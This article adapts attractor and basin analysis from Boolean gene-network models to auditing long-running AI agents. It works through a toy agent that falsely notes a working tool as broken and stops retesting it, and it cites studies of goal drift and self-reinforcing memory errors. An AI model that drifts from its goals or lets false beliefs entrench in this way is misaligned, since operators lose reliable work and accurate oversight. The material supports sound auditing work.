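# Attractor and basin analysis for auditing the long-run behavior of deployed AI agents

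## Attractors, basins and agents that act in a loop

Attractor and basin analysis is a family of methods for finding which lasting patterns a system can settle into and how many of its possible starting points lead to each. Biologists use it on models of gene regulation. It might also help people who audit AI agents, meaning language models connected to software that lets them use tools, take actions and keep notes between tasks. An auditor can test such an agent for an afternoon, but the agent may then run for two months, reading its own old notes and working on files it has changed. The short test doesn't show what pattern of behavior the agent will have settled into by the end.

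Most current tests are short. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) compares them to exams, with one bounded task in a clean environment and a score after minutes or hours. The deployments it considers run for weeks to months. The study ran five simulated towns of agents for 15 days. Roles and starting conditions were identical, but the outcomes ranged from stable self-government to the loss of the whole population. Each town ran on a different model or mixture of models, so the study does not show a single system ending up in different places, which a basin analysis would look for. The towns' differences became visible within the first week, which is early in a deployment but still far too late for a benchmark to catch. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), most models did extremely well on single-turn tests, but many agents drifted from their goals under pressure from a long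 context. The paper recommends long simulated runs before deployment.

### The terms

The *state* of a system is everything that determines what it does next, apart from the update rule and chance. An agent's state includes the text in its context window (the model's input at that step), its stored notes, and anything in its surroundings that its actions can change, such as a queue of support tickets.

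The *update rule* maps the current state to the next state, or to a probability distribution over possible next states. In a board game, the rule would be the legal moves plus the players' habits in choosing among them.

In a *closed loop*, a system's outputs change its later inputs. An agent that writes a note on Monday and reads it on Tuesday is in a closed loop, unlike a translation program that keeps nothing from one document to the next.

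*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a language-model agent runs in a loop. The harness, the software around the model, selects part of the state and passes it to the model as text. The model produces an action. The harness then combines the old state, the action and the environment's response into a new state, and the cycle repeats. Information from earlier steps reaches the model only through the input the harness gives it.

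So the update rule belongs to the whole deployed system, and changing the harness changes the rule. The effect can be large. Zhang and colleagues cite a software benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% under one harness and 55.4% under another. An audit of a model in one harness therefore doesn't cover the same model in another. Zhang and colleagues define the state as only the context window and persistent memory, which seems too narrow for long runs. If a growing backlog changes what the agent does next week, the state has to include the backlog too.

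An *attractor* is a set of states that the system cannot leave once inside, and that contains no smaller set with the same property. It can be a single state or a cycle. *Current approaches to gene regulatory network modelling* gives a three-gene example with one attractor of each kind. With 1 for a gene that is on and 0 for one that is off, the single state is 001 and the cycle alternates between 101 and 010.

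An attractor's *basin of attraction* is the set of states that lead to it. The word comes from geography, where a lake's basin is all the land from which rain drains into it. The *transient* is the part of a run before the system settles into an attractor.

A *Boolean network* is a model whose variables are each on or off and follow logical rules, such as "gene A switches on if gene B is on and gene C is off". With N variables, there are 2^N possible states. If all the variables update at once and chance plays no part, every state has exactly one successor. Because the number of states is finite, the system must eventually return to a state it has already been in, and from then on it repeats itself. Every state therefore leads to exactly one attractor, and the basins divide the set of states without overlap, so their sizes add up to 2^N (Bavisetty, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025, *Upper bound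 for the stability of Boolean networks*).

None of that is guaranteed for a running agent, because chance affects its behavior and nobody has written down its full state. An observer sees a *regime*, a lasting pattern of behavior, whether or not anyone has shown it to be an attractor. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) studies language models that receive their own output as input. It uses recurrence, clustering and similar measurements as working diagnostics, not as proof of attractors in the classical sense.

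### An invented agent with three variables

The agent below is an invention, for illustration only. It has a tool that works perfectly well throughout, and three on-off variables describe its state:

- B: its memory contains a note that the tool is broken.
- W: it is using a workaround instead of the tool.
- U: unfinished work is piling up.

All three update at once, by these rules:

- Next B = W. After a step with the workaround, the agent has no fresh result from the tool and records it as broken. After a step with the tool itself, it has seen the tool work and deletes any note.
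- Next W = B. The agent picks its next method from the note as it stood at the start of the step.
- Next U = W. The workaround is slow, so work piles up. The tool is fast enough to clear any backlog.

Three variables give eight states, written here in the order B, W, U.

| State now | Next state | What happens in the step | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 000 | Uses the tool, no backlog | 000 |
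| 001 | 000 | Uses the tool, clears the backlog | 000 |
| 010 | 101 | Uses the workaround, records the tool as broken | Cycle 010–101 |
| 011 | 101 | The same, with a backlog already there | Cycle 010–101 |
| 100 | 010 | Uses the tool and deletes the note, but has already chosen the workaround for next time | Cycle 010–101 |
| 101 | 010 | The same, and clears the backlog | Cycle 010–101 |
| 110 | 111 | Uses the workaround, keeps the note, backlog starts | 111 |
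| 111 | 111 | The same, and the backlog stays | 111 |

There are three attractors. Counting the attractors' own states, two states lead to 000, two lead to 111, and four lead to the cycle between 010 and 101. No run takes more than one step to settle.

State 111 is the one to worry about. The tool has worked all along, but the agent has a note in memory that it is broken, so the agent uses the workaround and never retests the tool. Nothing then contradicts the note, so it stays in memory while the work piles up. Every step is reasonable given the memory the agent has.

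In the cycle, the agent keeps deleting the note and writing it again. This attractor depends on the assumption that everything updates at the same instant. If B changed slightly before W, or W slightly before B, the agent would end up in 000 or 111 instead.

U does not influence any variable, including itself. Removing it leaves a two-variable network in which each variable copies the other, which Bavisetty and colleagues use as their first example. But U is probably the variable that the operator watches. If an auditor checks once and finds a backlog, the system could be in any of four states. From 001 the agent is about to recover for good, from 011 and 101 it will flip back and forth, and from 111 it is stuck, so a single observation of the backlog cannot rule out any of the system's long-run outcomes.

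Deleting only the false note also fails to repair the agent. If someone deletes it while the agent is in 111, the state becomes 011. The agent is still using the workaround, and the note is back one step later. This moves the agent from the stuck state to the cycle. To get it to 000, someone has to delete the note and stop the workaround at the same time.

### The same trap in real agents

*Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case very close to 111. An agent calls an outside service several times and gets timeouts. The cause might be temporary, such as a limit on requests, but the agent's memory can hold only one conclusion, so the agent records that the service failed. It then becomes less likely to call the service again and misses results that could have corrected the entry. The paper calls this self-reinforcing error. According to the paper, overwriting the entry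 with "the service works" doesn't help much either, because the next passing timeout flips it back. This resembles the cycle, except that an outside event drives each flip.

Their remedy is a memory that keeps several explanations at once, each with a probability that the software caps at 0.99, so that the agent still has some reason to retry the tool. This changes the update rule. If the agent retries even occasionally, it can leave 111, so 111 is no longer an attractor.

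Deleting a bad note can fail to remove the error in real agents as well. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, study agents that store general rules and summaries distilled from their own past runs. A faulty rule shapes the next run, and the new rule the agent distills from that run repeats the error. The error can therefore persist after the agent stops using the original rule. They propose a design that keeps only the records of what happened and creates new guidance for each task. This design had the highest overall success on held-out tasks among the memory designs they compared.

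*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports that agents that kept rewriting their stored lessons in place reached 43.2% accuracy, against 76.6% for agents that kept the raw records and distilled nothing. This is good evidence that the loop through memory lowers accuracy, but weaker evidence for attractors, since a memory that gets steadily worse has not yet settled.

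### Where the ideas come from

Stuart Kauffman introduced Boolean networks as models of gene regulation in *Metabolic stability and epigenesis in randomly constructed genetic nets* (1969). He treated each gene as an on-off device and wired large numbers of them together at random. When two or three other genes directly affected each gene, the networks still settled into a limited number of repeating patterns, or attractors. That number roughly matched the number of cell types in an organism with as many genes. Kauffman interpreted each attractor as a cell type, so that a liver cell and a skin cell run the same network but sit in different attractors. He also added noise, which could move a network from one attractor to at most a few of the others.

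Biologists have since built hundreds of such models, including some of the yeast cell cycle, and use them to look for interventions that would shift a system from a diseased pattern to a healthy one. An auditor of AI agents faces a problem of the same form. The agent has one update rule but several patterns it might settle into, and the auditor needs to know which it will reach and what could move it to another. The mathematics applies to anything with a state and an update rule, but it is much less clear whether anyone can write down an agent's state in a usable form.

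Kauffman's reading of attractors as cell types has been questioned even in biology. *The regulatory network of E. coli metabolism as a Boolean dynamical system* found that, in a fixed chemical environment, the genes' starting state had little or no effect on which attractor the network reached. Changing the environment produced different attractors. The paper left open whether Kauffman's reading holds for multicellular organisms. Agents could resemble the bacterium. If users and tasks determine which regime an agent ends in, and its starting memory hardly matters, an auditor would learn more by varying the users and tasks than by sampling starting memories.

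### Other meanings of "basin"

Two other uses of the word are common in writing about AI. Cherukuri and Varshney (2026), in *Hallucination Basins*, and Chytas and Singh (2026), in *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, use it for regions inside a model toward which its internal activity converges from layer to layer. This convergence happens within the model's computation, not over weeks of deployment. The other use concerns successive versions of a system. Paul Christiano, in *Corrigibility* (2017), claims that an AI close enough to accepting human correction will tend to become more correctable and better aligned as people and the AI itself improve it. Jeremy Gillen disputes this in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025).

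### What an audit would need

To assess an agent's long-run behavior, an auditor would need to know which regimes the agent can settle into and how probable and harmful each one is. Multiplying each harm by its probability and adding the results gives a single figure for risk.

The list of attractors for the invented agent is complete because someone can check all eight states by hand. State 000 involves no harm, state 111 has a permanent backlog, and the cycle has a backlog every other step. How bad a backlog is depends on what the work was.

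The table implies probabilities of a quarter for 000, a quarter for 111 and a half for the cycle, but only if all eight starting states are equally likely, and no operator deploys an agent that way. A new agent normally starts with an empty memory and no backlog, which is state 000. Without a disturbance it stays there forever, so the other two regimes have zero probability. If the tool goes down for a minute and the agent writes a note, the state becomes 100, which leads to the cycle. If the agent has also switched to the workaround by the time the tool recovers, the state is 110, and the agent never uses the tool again.

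## How attractors are found in biological network models

The most direct way to find every attractor of a Boolean network is to list all its states, draw an arrow from each state to every state that can follow it, and look for the smallest sets of states that no arrow leaves. The table for the invented agent shows this method applied to eight states.

A network can have too many states to list. Pastva, Park and colleagues (2024), in *An open problem*, worked with the Biodivine Boolean Models collection of 230 published biological networks, which have about 58 variables on average. A network of 58 variables has 2^58 states, or about 2.9 × 10^17. A computer that checked a billion of them per second would need roughly nine years. Most of the methods below therefore avoid listing every state.

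### One clock or many

The arrows depend on when the variables change. Under *synchronous updating*, which the invented agent has used so far, all variables change at once and every state has a single successor. Under *asynchronous updating*, one variable changes at a time, usually picked at random, so a state can have as many successors as there are variables. Mizera, Pang and colleagues (2017), in *Taming Asynchrony for Attractor Detection in Large Boolean Networks*, consider this more realistic for biology, where different parts of a system change at different speeds. Synchronous attractors are single states or simple loops, but asynchronous attractors can also contain many interconnected loops. A set of states is an asynchronous attractor if every state in it can reach every other and none can reach a state outside it.

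In this version of the invented agent, one variable changes at a time. The variables are listed in the same order as before: B (false note in memory), W (workaround in use), and U (unfinished work). B copies W, W copies B, and U copies W.

| State now | If B updates | If W updates | If U updates | Where it can end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 000 | 000 | 000 | 000 |
| 001 | 001 | 001 | 000 | 000 |
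| 010 | 110 | 000 | 011 | 000 or 111 |
| 011 | 111 | 001 | 011 | 000 or 111 |
| 100 | 000 | 110 | 100 | 000 or 111 |
| 101 | 001 | 111 | 100 | 000 or 111 |
| 110 | 110 | 110 | 111 | 111 |
| 111 | 111 | 111 | 111 | 111 |

The cycle between 010 and 101 disappears because B and W agree permanently once either copies the other. Only 000 and 111 remain as attractors, so the cycle was an artifact of assuming that all nodes update simultaneously.

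Pastva and colleagues show the same effect in the two-variable core of this network, B and W without U, and cite a theorem by A. Richard that explains it. Under asynchronous updating, an attractor with more than one state requires a feedback loop through which a variable can oppose its own value. The agent's only loop, from the note to the workaround and back, always reinforces itself.

Khaled and Benhamou (2019), in *An ASP-based Approach for Attractor Enumeration in Synchronous and Asynchronous Boolean Networks*, give an example of a two-gene network that has an opposing loop but still loses its cycle under asynchronous updating. Gene 1 copies gene 2, and gene 2 updates to on if gene 1 is on and gene 2 is off, and to off otherwise. With synchronous updating, the network has two attractors, the state 00 and a cycle between 10 and 01, but with asynchronous updating it has only 00.

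The choice of update order may matter less in practice than these examples suggest. Khaled and Benhamou computed attractors both ways for three published networks. They found 6 both ways for the yeast cell cycle, 11 and 12 for fission yeast, and 2 both ways for T-helper cells, a type of immune cell. They attribute the agreement to the networks having many more single-state attractors than cycles. Update order doesn't affect a single-state attractor, because every rule already returns its variable's current value.

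A synchronous cycle isn't always a mistake. Pastva and colleagues mention two models of the cell cycle in which a biologically supported cycle appears under synchronous updating but not under asynchronous updating. Biologists often have to guess at the timing of updates. An auditor of AI agents may have an easier time, since anyone with the code can read the order in which the harness runs its steps. If the harness updates the note before it picks the method, a model that changes both at once would predict flip-flopping that can't occur in the real agent.

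### Storing sets of states compactly

A *binary decision diagram* stores a set of states as a flowchart. The chart branches on the value of one variable at a time, and each path ends at either "in the set" or "not in the set". The software merges identical parts of the chart, which saves memory.

For the set of states in which B equals W, the chart needs one branching point for B and two for W. If the agent had fifty more variables that didn't affect membership, the set would contain 2^52 states, about 4.5 quadrillion, but the chart would still have three branching points.

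The same format can represent the arrows. Mizera and colleagues add a second copy of each variable for its next value, so that one chart can separate valid transitions from invalid ones. Software can then compute all the successors or all the predecessors of a whole set of states in one operation.

A search for attractors can then pick a state, compute every state reachable from it, and check whether all of those can get back to it. If they can, the reachable set is an attractor, and the search can discard every state that leads to it. For the agent with one variable changing at a time, starting from 111 classifies six of the eight states at once, leaving 000 and 001. State 001 leads to 000, but 000 can't get back to 001, so 001 is not in an attractor and 000 is an attractor by itself.

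This works well when the sets have simple descriptions. When they don't, the chart can grow about as fast as the list it was supposed to replace. Mizera and colleagues point out that asynchronous updating makes this worse because it multiplies the number of arrows.

### Splitting the network into blocks

Another way to save work is to use the wiring, meaning which variables appear in which rules. Variables that influence one another in a loop go into the same block, together with any outside variables that feed into it. Influence between blocks runs in only one direction. Mizera and colleagues start with the blocks that depend on nothing else, find their attractors, and then solve the downstream blocks separately for each of those attractors.

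In the agent, B and W form a block, and U comes after it because U depends on W and nothing depends on U. With asynchronous updating, the first block has four states and two attractors, one with both variables off and one with both on. U goes to 0 if W settles at 0, and to 1 if W settles at 1. This gives the full attractors, 000 and 111, without requiring the eight-state table.

The reduction is much larger in a big network. A network of sixty variables has roughly 10^18 states, but if it splits into three blocks of twenty, the blocks have about three million states in total. A downstream block needs a separate pass for each attractor upstream of it, so the search actually processes more than three million states. Older methods solved the blocks separately and combined the results afterwards. This works for synchronous networks, but Mizera and colleagues warn that in asynchronous networks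 it can produce attractors that the full network doesn't have.

### Trap spaces

A *trap space* is a set of states that the system cannot leave, defined by fixing some variables and keeping the others free. A star usually marks each free variable, so 00* means that B and W are off and U can be either on or off.

Some inescapable sets are not trap spaces. *Scalable Counting of Minimal Trap Spaces and Fixed Points in Boolean Networks* (Kabir, 2025) gives a two-variable network that can never leave the set {00, 01, 11}. This set is not a trap space because no choice of fixed variables picks out exactly those three states.

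Trap spaces are easy to check because each variable is either fixed or free. Each fixed variable's rule must return its fixed value for every setting of the free variables. With B and W both at 0, each copies a 0, so both stay at 0 and 00\* is a trap space. The same reasoning gives 11\*. Fixing B alone doesn't work, because B copies W and W is free. Fixing B at 0 and W at 1 doesn't work, because B would switch on. The complete list for the agent is \*\*\*, 00\*, 11\*, 000 and 111.

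This check uses only the rules, so trap spaces are the same under synchronous and asynchronous updating. A trap space that contains no smaller one is *minimal*, and every minimal trap space contains at least one attractor under either scheme. The agent's minimal trap spaces are 000 and 111. The synchronous cycle lies in neither, so an analyst who started from trap spaces would have had reason to doubt the cycle.

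Programs often use *answer set programming* to find trap spaces in larger networks. The analyst writes the conditions as logical statements, and a general-purpose solver finds all the combinations of values that satisfy them. Some networks have too many minimal trap spaces to list. For these, Kabir adapted an approximate counting method that estimates the number of minimal trap spaces, within a margin and at a confidence level that the user picks in advance.

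### Percolation and the succession diagram

Fixing some variables often forces the values of others. *Percolation* means putting the fixed values into the remaining rules, fixing any variable whose rule becomes constant, and repeating until nothing more changes. In 00*, U copies W, which is 0, so U must become 0 and 00* percolates to 000.

Working out which variables a fixed value forces can take several rounds. In *Mapping the attractor landscape of Boolean networks with biobalm*, Trinh, Park and colleagues (2025) give an example with four variables. Variable 1 is the opposite of variable 2, and variable 3 is 1 if either variable 1 or variable 2 is 1. Fixing variable 2 at 0 forces variable 1 to 1, which then forces variable 3 to 1, while variable 4 stays free.

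A *succession diagram* shows how the percolated trap spaces nest inside one another. The whole network is at the top, and the minimal trap spaces are at the bottom. Arrows lead from each trap space to the ones obtained by fixing a further set of variables. The agent's diagram has \*\*\* at the top, with one arrow to 000 and another to 111. Which of the two the agent reaches is settled as soon as B and W agree.

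In a bigger network, a path from the top of the diagram to the bottom passes several decisions, each of which rules out some outcomes. For an auditor, the diagram might be more useful than the list of attractors, because it shows when an outcome becomes unavoidable, which can be well before the system gets there. Trinh and colleagues also use it for repairs, choosing a small intervention at each branch that commits the system to the wanted side. For the agent, the wanted side is 00*, which fixes both B and W, so deleting the note alone is not enough.

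### Attractors outside every minimal trap space

Trap spaces can miss an attractor. Trinh and colleagues show this with the two-variable network f1 = f2 = x1 XOR x2, in which each variable switches on if exactly one of the two is currently on, and otherwise switches off.

From 00, neither variable changes. From 01 or 10, the variable that is off switches on, which gives 11. From 11, both rules return 0, but asynchronous updating changes only one variable at a time, so the network returns to 01 or 10 and cannot reach 00. The attractors are therefore {00} and {01, 10, 11}. The only trap spaces are ** and 00, so an analyst who looked only inside the minimal trap space, 00, would find only the first attractor.

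Such an attractor is called *motif-avoidant*. Update timing also matters here, but it has the opposite effect from the agent's case. With synchronous updating, 11 goes directly to 00, and the three-state attractor does not exist.

Motif-avoidant attractors seem to be very rare in models of real systems. Pastva and colleagues searched the 230 published models with asynchronous updating and found none. They covered every setting of the external inputs for 221 models and a sample of settings for the other nine. Because the sample is only 230 models, their 95% confidence interval for the share of realistic models with such an attractor runs from 0 to 1.3%. They also tested more than 100 million random networks. About 1.6% of the networks with ten variables that each depended on all ten had a motif-avoidant attractor. The share was well below 0.001% for networks with twenty or more variables and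 two inputs per variable.

Simplifying a model can create motif-avoidant attractors, however. Pastva and colleagues deleted variables from the published models one at a time, substituting each deleted variable's rule into the rules that used it. Among the roughly 750,000 simplified networks they could analyze, they found only nine motif-avoidant attractors, which came from simplifying two of the original models. But anyone who models an AI agent will have to simplify a great deal, and should probably check that an unexpected attractor remains when they restore some of the detail.

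### How hard the problem is

None of these methods is fast on every network. *Attractor detection and enumeration algorithms for Boolean networks* (Mori and Akutsu, 2022) reviews the theory. Finding one single-state attractor is NP-hard, meaning that a method that was fast in every case could also be used to solve a huge family of other problems for which no fast general method is known. Finding all of them is #P-hard, meaning that it is at least as hard as counting every solution to such a problem. Trinh and colleagues state both results for attractors in general. Long cycles are probably even harder to find than single-state attractors.

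In a single-state attractor, every variable already equals the value its rule returns. Finding one therefore means satisfying a list of logical conditions all at once, and deciding whether such a list has a solution is the textbook NP-hard problem.

These are worst cases, and sparse networks, in which each variable depends on only a few others, usually avoid them. One method that Mori and Akutsu describe assigns values to the variables one at a time and abandons a branch at the first contradiction. For the agent, if B is 0, setting W to 1 contradicts the rule that W copies B, so the method drops 010 and 011 before assigning a value to U. When rules have few inputs, the method can test them early and discard large parts of the search.

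With two inputs per variable, and the most influential variables first, the average running time grows as about 1.19^n for n variables, which is about 24,000 for 58 variables. With ten inputs per variable, it grows as 1.57^n, or about 2 × 10^11 for 58 variables, still far less than 2^58. The published models average about 2.3 inputs per variable. A low average running time doesn't guarantee that any particular network will be fast to analyze, since the problem remains NP-hard even with two inputs per variable.

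The kind of rule also affects how hard it is to find cycles. In *A Complete Complexity Dichotomy for Cyclic Attractor Detection in Boolean Networks*, Drobyshev and Bokov (2026) study the problem of finding a cycle of a given length, two or more, under synchronous updating. The problem is tractable if the rules are all pure ANDs, all pure ORs, or all built from XOR. It is NP-complete for every other family of rules.

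The agent's rules only copy values, so it is on the easy side. One of Drobyshev and Bokov's examples differs from the agent's network only in that the third variable switches on if either of the others is on. In the agent, that would mean a backlog that never clears during the cycle. Software for AI agents has many rules like "allow the action if an administrator asked for it, or if it is in scope and approved", which mixes OR with AND. A family that contains this rule falls on the hard side.

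### What biobalm can do

The tool biobalm, by Trinh and colleagues, combines most of these ideas for asynchronous networks. It builds on three earlier programs, using the succession diagram from pystablemotifs, binary decision diagrams from AEON.py, and a fast way of finding trap spaces from mts-nfvs.

The method begins by percolating the whole network, then finds the largest trap spaces inside it, percolates those, and repeats. By default, it expands independent blocks one after another to avoid exploring every order in which the same variables could become fixed. In a model of sex determination in mammals, this reduced the diagram from 36 trap spaces to 17, and the largest piece that needed its own attractor search from nine variables to three.

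The method then looks for attractors inside each trap space, excluding the smaller trap spaces within it, which are searched separately. To narrow down the candidates, it picks a set of variables that breaks every self-opposing feedback loop. When those variables are held fixed, everything else eventually settles, which leaves a manageable number of states to test. This step also finds motif-avoidant attractors.

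Trinh and colleagues tested biobalm on 16,768 cases, a mixture of published models with different inputs and random networks, with a one-hour limit for each. It solved 463 cases that AEON.py did not and 478 that mts-nfvs did not. Each gain is about 3% of the test set, so the older tools could already handle most of it. biobalm was the only tool to solve 75 of the cases. With a two-day limit, it failed on only 26 cases, mainly large models with more than 100,000 multi-state attractors, which take too long just to list.

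The tool's page on the Python package index, PyPI's *Boolean Attractor Landscape Mapper (biobalm)*, gives the range of network sizes as "hundreds or thousands of variables". By comparison, Mizera and colleagues put the limit of a 2006 method at about 50.

Trinh and colleagues also compared the succession diagrams of the 230 published models with those of 69,000 random networks of matching sizes. Most of the random networks had small diagrams. The diagrams of the published models varied much more in size, and some had several thousand trap spaces. In both groups the diagrams tended to be deep rather than broad, so a system reached its final pattern through a series of branch points, each with a few options.

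Even the random networks that imitated the biological networks' rules and wiring were too simple. The researchers conclude that the extra complexity probably comes from how feedback loops overlap across the whole network, not from the individual rules. If that holds for agent software too, reviewing each rule by itself would tell auditors little about how many ways the system can lock into a lasting pattern of behavior.

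### Committed outcomes without the full list

A complete list of attractors can be too long to be useful, and many of them may differ only in unimportant details. In *Relating biomarkers and phenotypes using dynamical trap spaces*, Pastva, Park and colleagues (2026) propose first picking a few marker variables that define the outcome of interest. A *dynamical phenotype* is then a commitment to one pattern of those markers that fixes as little as possible about everything else.

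Their small example has an external input, an internal switch and an output. The input turns on the switch, which then stays on. The output is steadily on if the input or the switch is on, and otherwise it flickers. With states written in that order, the attractors are 011, 111 and a flicker between 000 and 001. The trap space *11 covers the first two, which differ only in the input, because once the switch and the output are on, they stay on whatever the input is. With the output as the marker, the two phenotypes are steadily on and flickering.

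A phenotype consists of percolated trap spaces, each as large as possible while all the trap spaces inside it have the same marker values. Pastva and colleagues find these spaces with binary decision diagrams. The number of cases to work through depends on the number of marker patterns, not the number of attractors.

Their main test is a 70-variable model of how T-helper cells specialize. Its 13 external inputs can be combined in 8,192 ways, and it has 68,100 attractors. Using nine markers from the original study of the model, they found 30 phenotypes, made up of 145 trap spaces. The original study had tried 8 of the input combinations and sampled the starting states. It reported 17 groups of attractors, all of which reappear among the 30. Some of the 13 new phenotypes need input combinations that nobody had tried, and the sampling had missed others.

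Two of the T-cell model's 30 phenotypes exist under only 4 of the 8,192 input combinations. Eight combinations picked at random would include one of a given four about 0.4% of the time, which ought to worry anyone who tests agents in only a handful of settings. The starting state matters too, because every input combination allows more than one phenotype. In the previous section's bacterial network, by contrast, the environment nearly determined the outcome.

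The results depend on the markers. Pastva and colleagues also let an algorithm pick five variables with a strong influence on the rest of the network, which gave 32 phenotypes that matched the first 30 only loosely. In an audit, the markers would reflect the problems the auditor had anticipated, such as a growing backlog or a disabled safety check, and two attractors that differed only in some other harmful way would be grouped together. The method also uses only trap spaces, so it would miss a motif-avoidant attractor.

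### What the methods need as input

These methods all require explicit update rules, not just the ability to run the system. Pastva and colleagues write each rule as a logical expression. Their software then substitutes a fixed value and simplifies the expression, or checks whether the result is the same for every value of the free variables.

A language model's weights determine its output probabilities exactly, but through arithmetic on billions of numbers, not rules in this form. That arithmetic has no variable for "the note says the tool is broken" that someone could set to 1 to simplify the rest. The rule that W copies B covers every context that contains the note. An auditor can run the model on a thousand such contexts, which gives evidence for the rule but doesn't prove that it holds in all of them.

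The software around the model is a better candidate because its flags and permissions are discrete and programmers wrote the rules that change them. Suppose a harness disables a tool after an error, and no code re-enables it. If D means "disabled" and E means "error", the rule is `next D = D OR E`. Once D is 1, it stays 1 whatever E is, so D = 1 is a trap space. This holds for any language model in the harness, and an auditor could establish it without running the agent.

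That method would not find the false-note trap, because only half of the loop is in the code. The harness stores the note, but the model produces the workaround in response to it, so an auditor would have to estimate that half by watching the agent run.

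## How basin size and basin stability are measured

If a model is small enough, measuring a basin means counting the states that lead to its attractor. Li, Long and colleagues (2004), in *The Yeast Cell-Cycle Network Is Robustly Designed*, did this for the proteins that control cell division in budding yeast. Their model has 11 on-off variables, each standing for a protein or a group of related proteins, and all update at once. A variable switches on if more of its active inputs promote it than inhibit it, switches off if more inhibit it, and stays as it is if they balance. The exception is that variables with no inhibitors switch off when they get no active input.

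Li and colleagues ran the model from all 2,048 states. Every run ended in one of seven single-state attractors.

| Basin size | Share of all states | Variables that are on in the attractor |
|---|---|---|
| 1,764 | 86.1% | Cdh1, Sic1 |
| 151 | 7.4% | SBF, Cln1,2 |
| 109 | 5.3% | MBF, Cdh1, Sic1 |
| 9 | 0.4% | Sic1 |
| 7 | 0.3% | MBF, Sic1 |
| 7 | 0.3% | None |
| 1 | 0.05% | Cdh1 |

The attractor in the first row is G1, the phase in which a real yeast cell grows and waits for the signal to divide. Li and colleagues took the 86% share to mean that the cell's resting state is extremely stable, and that evolution had probably favored networks with this property. The share barely depended on the details of the rules, and was 90% with much stronger inhibition and slower decay.

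The 86% basin is fairly weak evidence of design, though, because about one in ten random networks with the same numbers of variables and links had a basin at least as large. The yeast model is more unusual in that most of its runs merge onto the same path before they reach G1. Only 0.25% of the random networks showed as much merging.

The 86% also counts every state once, so it is the probability of ending in G1 only if each of the 11 variables is set by a fair coin toss, which doesn't happen in a cell. Another way to test a model is to disturb the states that the cell actually passes through. *Boolean network model predicts cell cycle sequence of fission yeast* (2007) did this for a related species by flipping one variable at one step of the normal division sequence, and the model still reached G1 in 90 of 100 cases. That figure measures recovery from small errors during normal operation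 rather than the outcome from a random state.

### When basins overlap

The yeast basins add up to 2,048 because every state has one successor. With asynchronous updating, a state can lead to several attractors. Su and Pang (2021) therefore use two kinds of basin in *Target Control of Asynchronous Boolean Networks*. The *weak basin* of an attractor contains every state from which the system can reach it. The *strong basin* contains only the states from which it is the one attractor the system can reach.

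For the invented agent (B for the false note, W for the workaround, U for unfinished work), the strong basin of 000 contains 000 and 001, and the strong basin of 111 contains 110 and 111. The other four states, in which B and W differ, belong to both weak basins. Each weak basin therefore has six states, and their sizes add up to twelve, although the system has only eight states.

Su and Pang use the distinction to plan repairs. A one-off change has to put the system into the strong basin of the target, or the system might drift back. Deleting the note in 111 gives 011, which is only in the weak basin of 000, so the repair might not work. A change held in place for a while can work even if it only puts the system into the weak basin. If a filter keeps the note out of memory until the agent next picks its method, W copies the 0 and the agent is certain to recover.

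An attractor's weak basin is the set of states that have some path to it. *Refining Boolean models with the partial most permissive scheme* measures how reachable an attractor is by counting these states. This can make the attractor look easier to reach than it is, because a state counts fully even if the path requires a very unlikely order of updates.

### From paths to probabilities

To do better, an analyst has to say how likely each update is. Suppose the agent updates one of its three variables at random at each step, and let p be the probability of ending in 000 from state 011. The agent will end in 111 if B updates first and in 000 if W updates first. If U updates first, the state stays the same, so the probability is still p. Each of the three variables updates first a third of the time, so p = 1/3 + p/3, which gives p = 1/2.

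The other three undecided states also split evenly, because U has no influence and B and W are equally likely to update first. Attractor 000 therefore gets its own two states plus half of the four undecided ones, which is half of the total, compared with a quarter under synchronous updating.

These probabilities depend on timing even when the weak and strong basins don't. If the harness refreshed the note twice as often as it picked a method, B would go first two times out of three. The agent would then reach 000 with probability 2/3 from 100 and 1/3 from 010.

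Mendes, Henriques and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Attractor Reachability in Asynchronous Logical Models*, give the general formula. They treat the network as a Markov chain, meaning a system whose next-state probabilities depend only on its present state. Matrix Q holds the probabilities of moving from one unsettled state to another, and matrix L the probabilities of moving from an unsettled state directly into each attractor. The probabilities of ending in each attractor are then

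(I − Q)⁻¹ L

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse equals I + Q + Q² + …, so the formula adds up the runs that settle after one step, two steps, three steps and so on.

The matrices are too large to write down for most networks, so Mendes and colleagues offer two programs that work from the rules. Firefront puts probability 1 on the starting state and passes it along the arrows, setting aside any state whose probability falls below a threshold. The total probability set aside by the end limits the error in the answer. Avatar simulates random runs. An ordinary simulation can circle a loop for a very long time before leaving it, so when Avatar returns to a state, it replaces the loop with direct jumps to the exits, each with the correct probability.

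### Basin stability

The states of a system with continuous variables can't be counted, and the older way to judge its stability was to consider a tiny push away from the attractor. If the system returns, it is stable, and the speed of return measures how stable. *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm* (Menck, Heitzig and colleagues, 2013) uses a simple model of the Amazon rainforest to show how this can mislead. Trees help to produce the rain they need, so the forest regrows if tree cover is above a critical level and disappears if it is below. As the climate dries, the critical level rises, but a lightly damaged forest still recovers at exactly the same speed, so an observer who watched only small disturbances would see no warning.

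Suppose that the critical level rises from 20% cover to 50%, and that a disturbance is equally likely to leave any cover between 0 and 100%. The probability of recovery falls from 0.8 to 0.5. That probability is the *basin stability* of the forest. Schultz, Menck and colleagues (2016), in *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation*, define it for an attractor A with basin B as

S(A) = ∫ 1_B(x) dμ(x)

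Here μ is the reference distribution, which gives the probability of each starting state or disturbance. The *indicator function* 1_B(x) is 1 if x is in the basin and 0 if it isn't. The integral is the average of these values, weighted by μ. With a finite number of states, the integral is the sum of the probabilities of the states in the basin. If all states are equally likely, this sum is the fraction of states in the basin, such as the 86% for yeast.

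Menck and colleagues suggest extending the measure to random systems with a probabilistic notion of a basin. The natural way is to replace the 0 or 1 for each state x with the probability of reaching A from x. Suppose 80% of disturbances leave the agent with random updates in 100 and 20% leave it in 110. The basin stability of 000 is then 0.8 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.4, compared with 0.5 when all eight states were equally likely. Neither figure means much without its distribution of disturbances, and choosing that distribution for a deployed agent is a separate problem.

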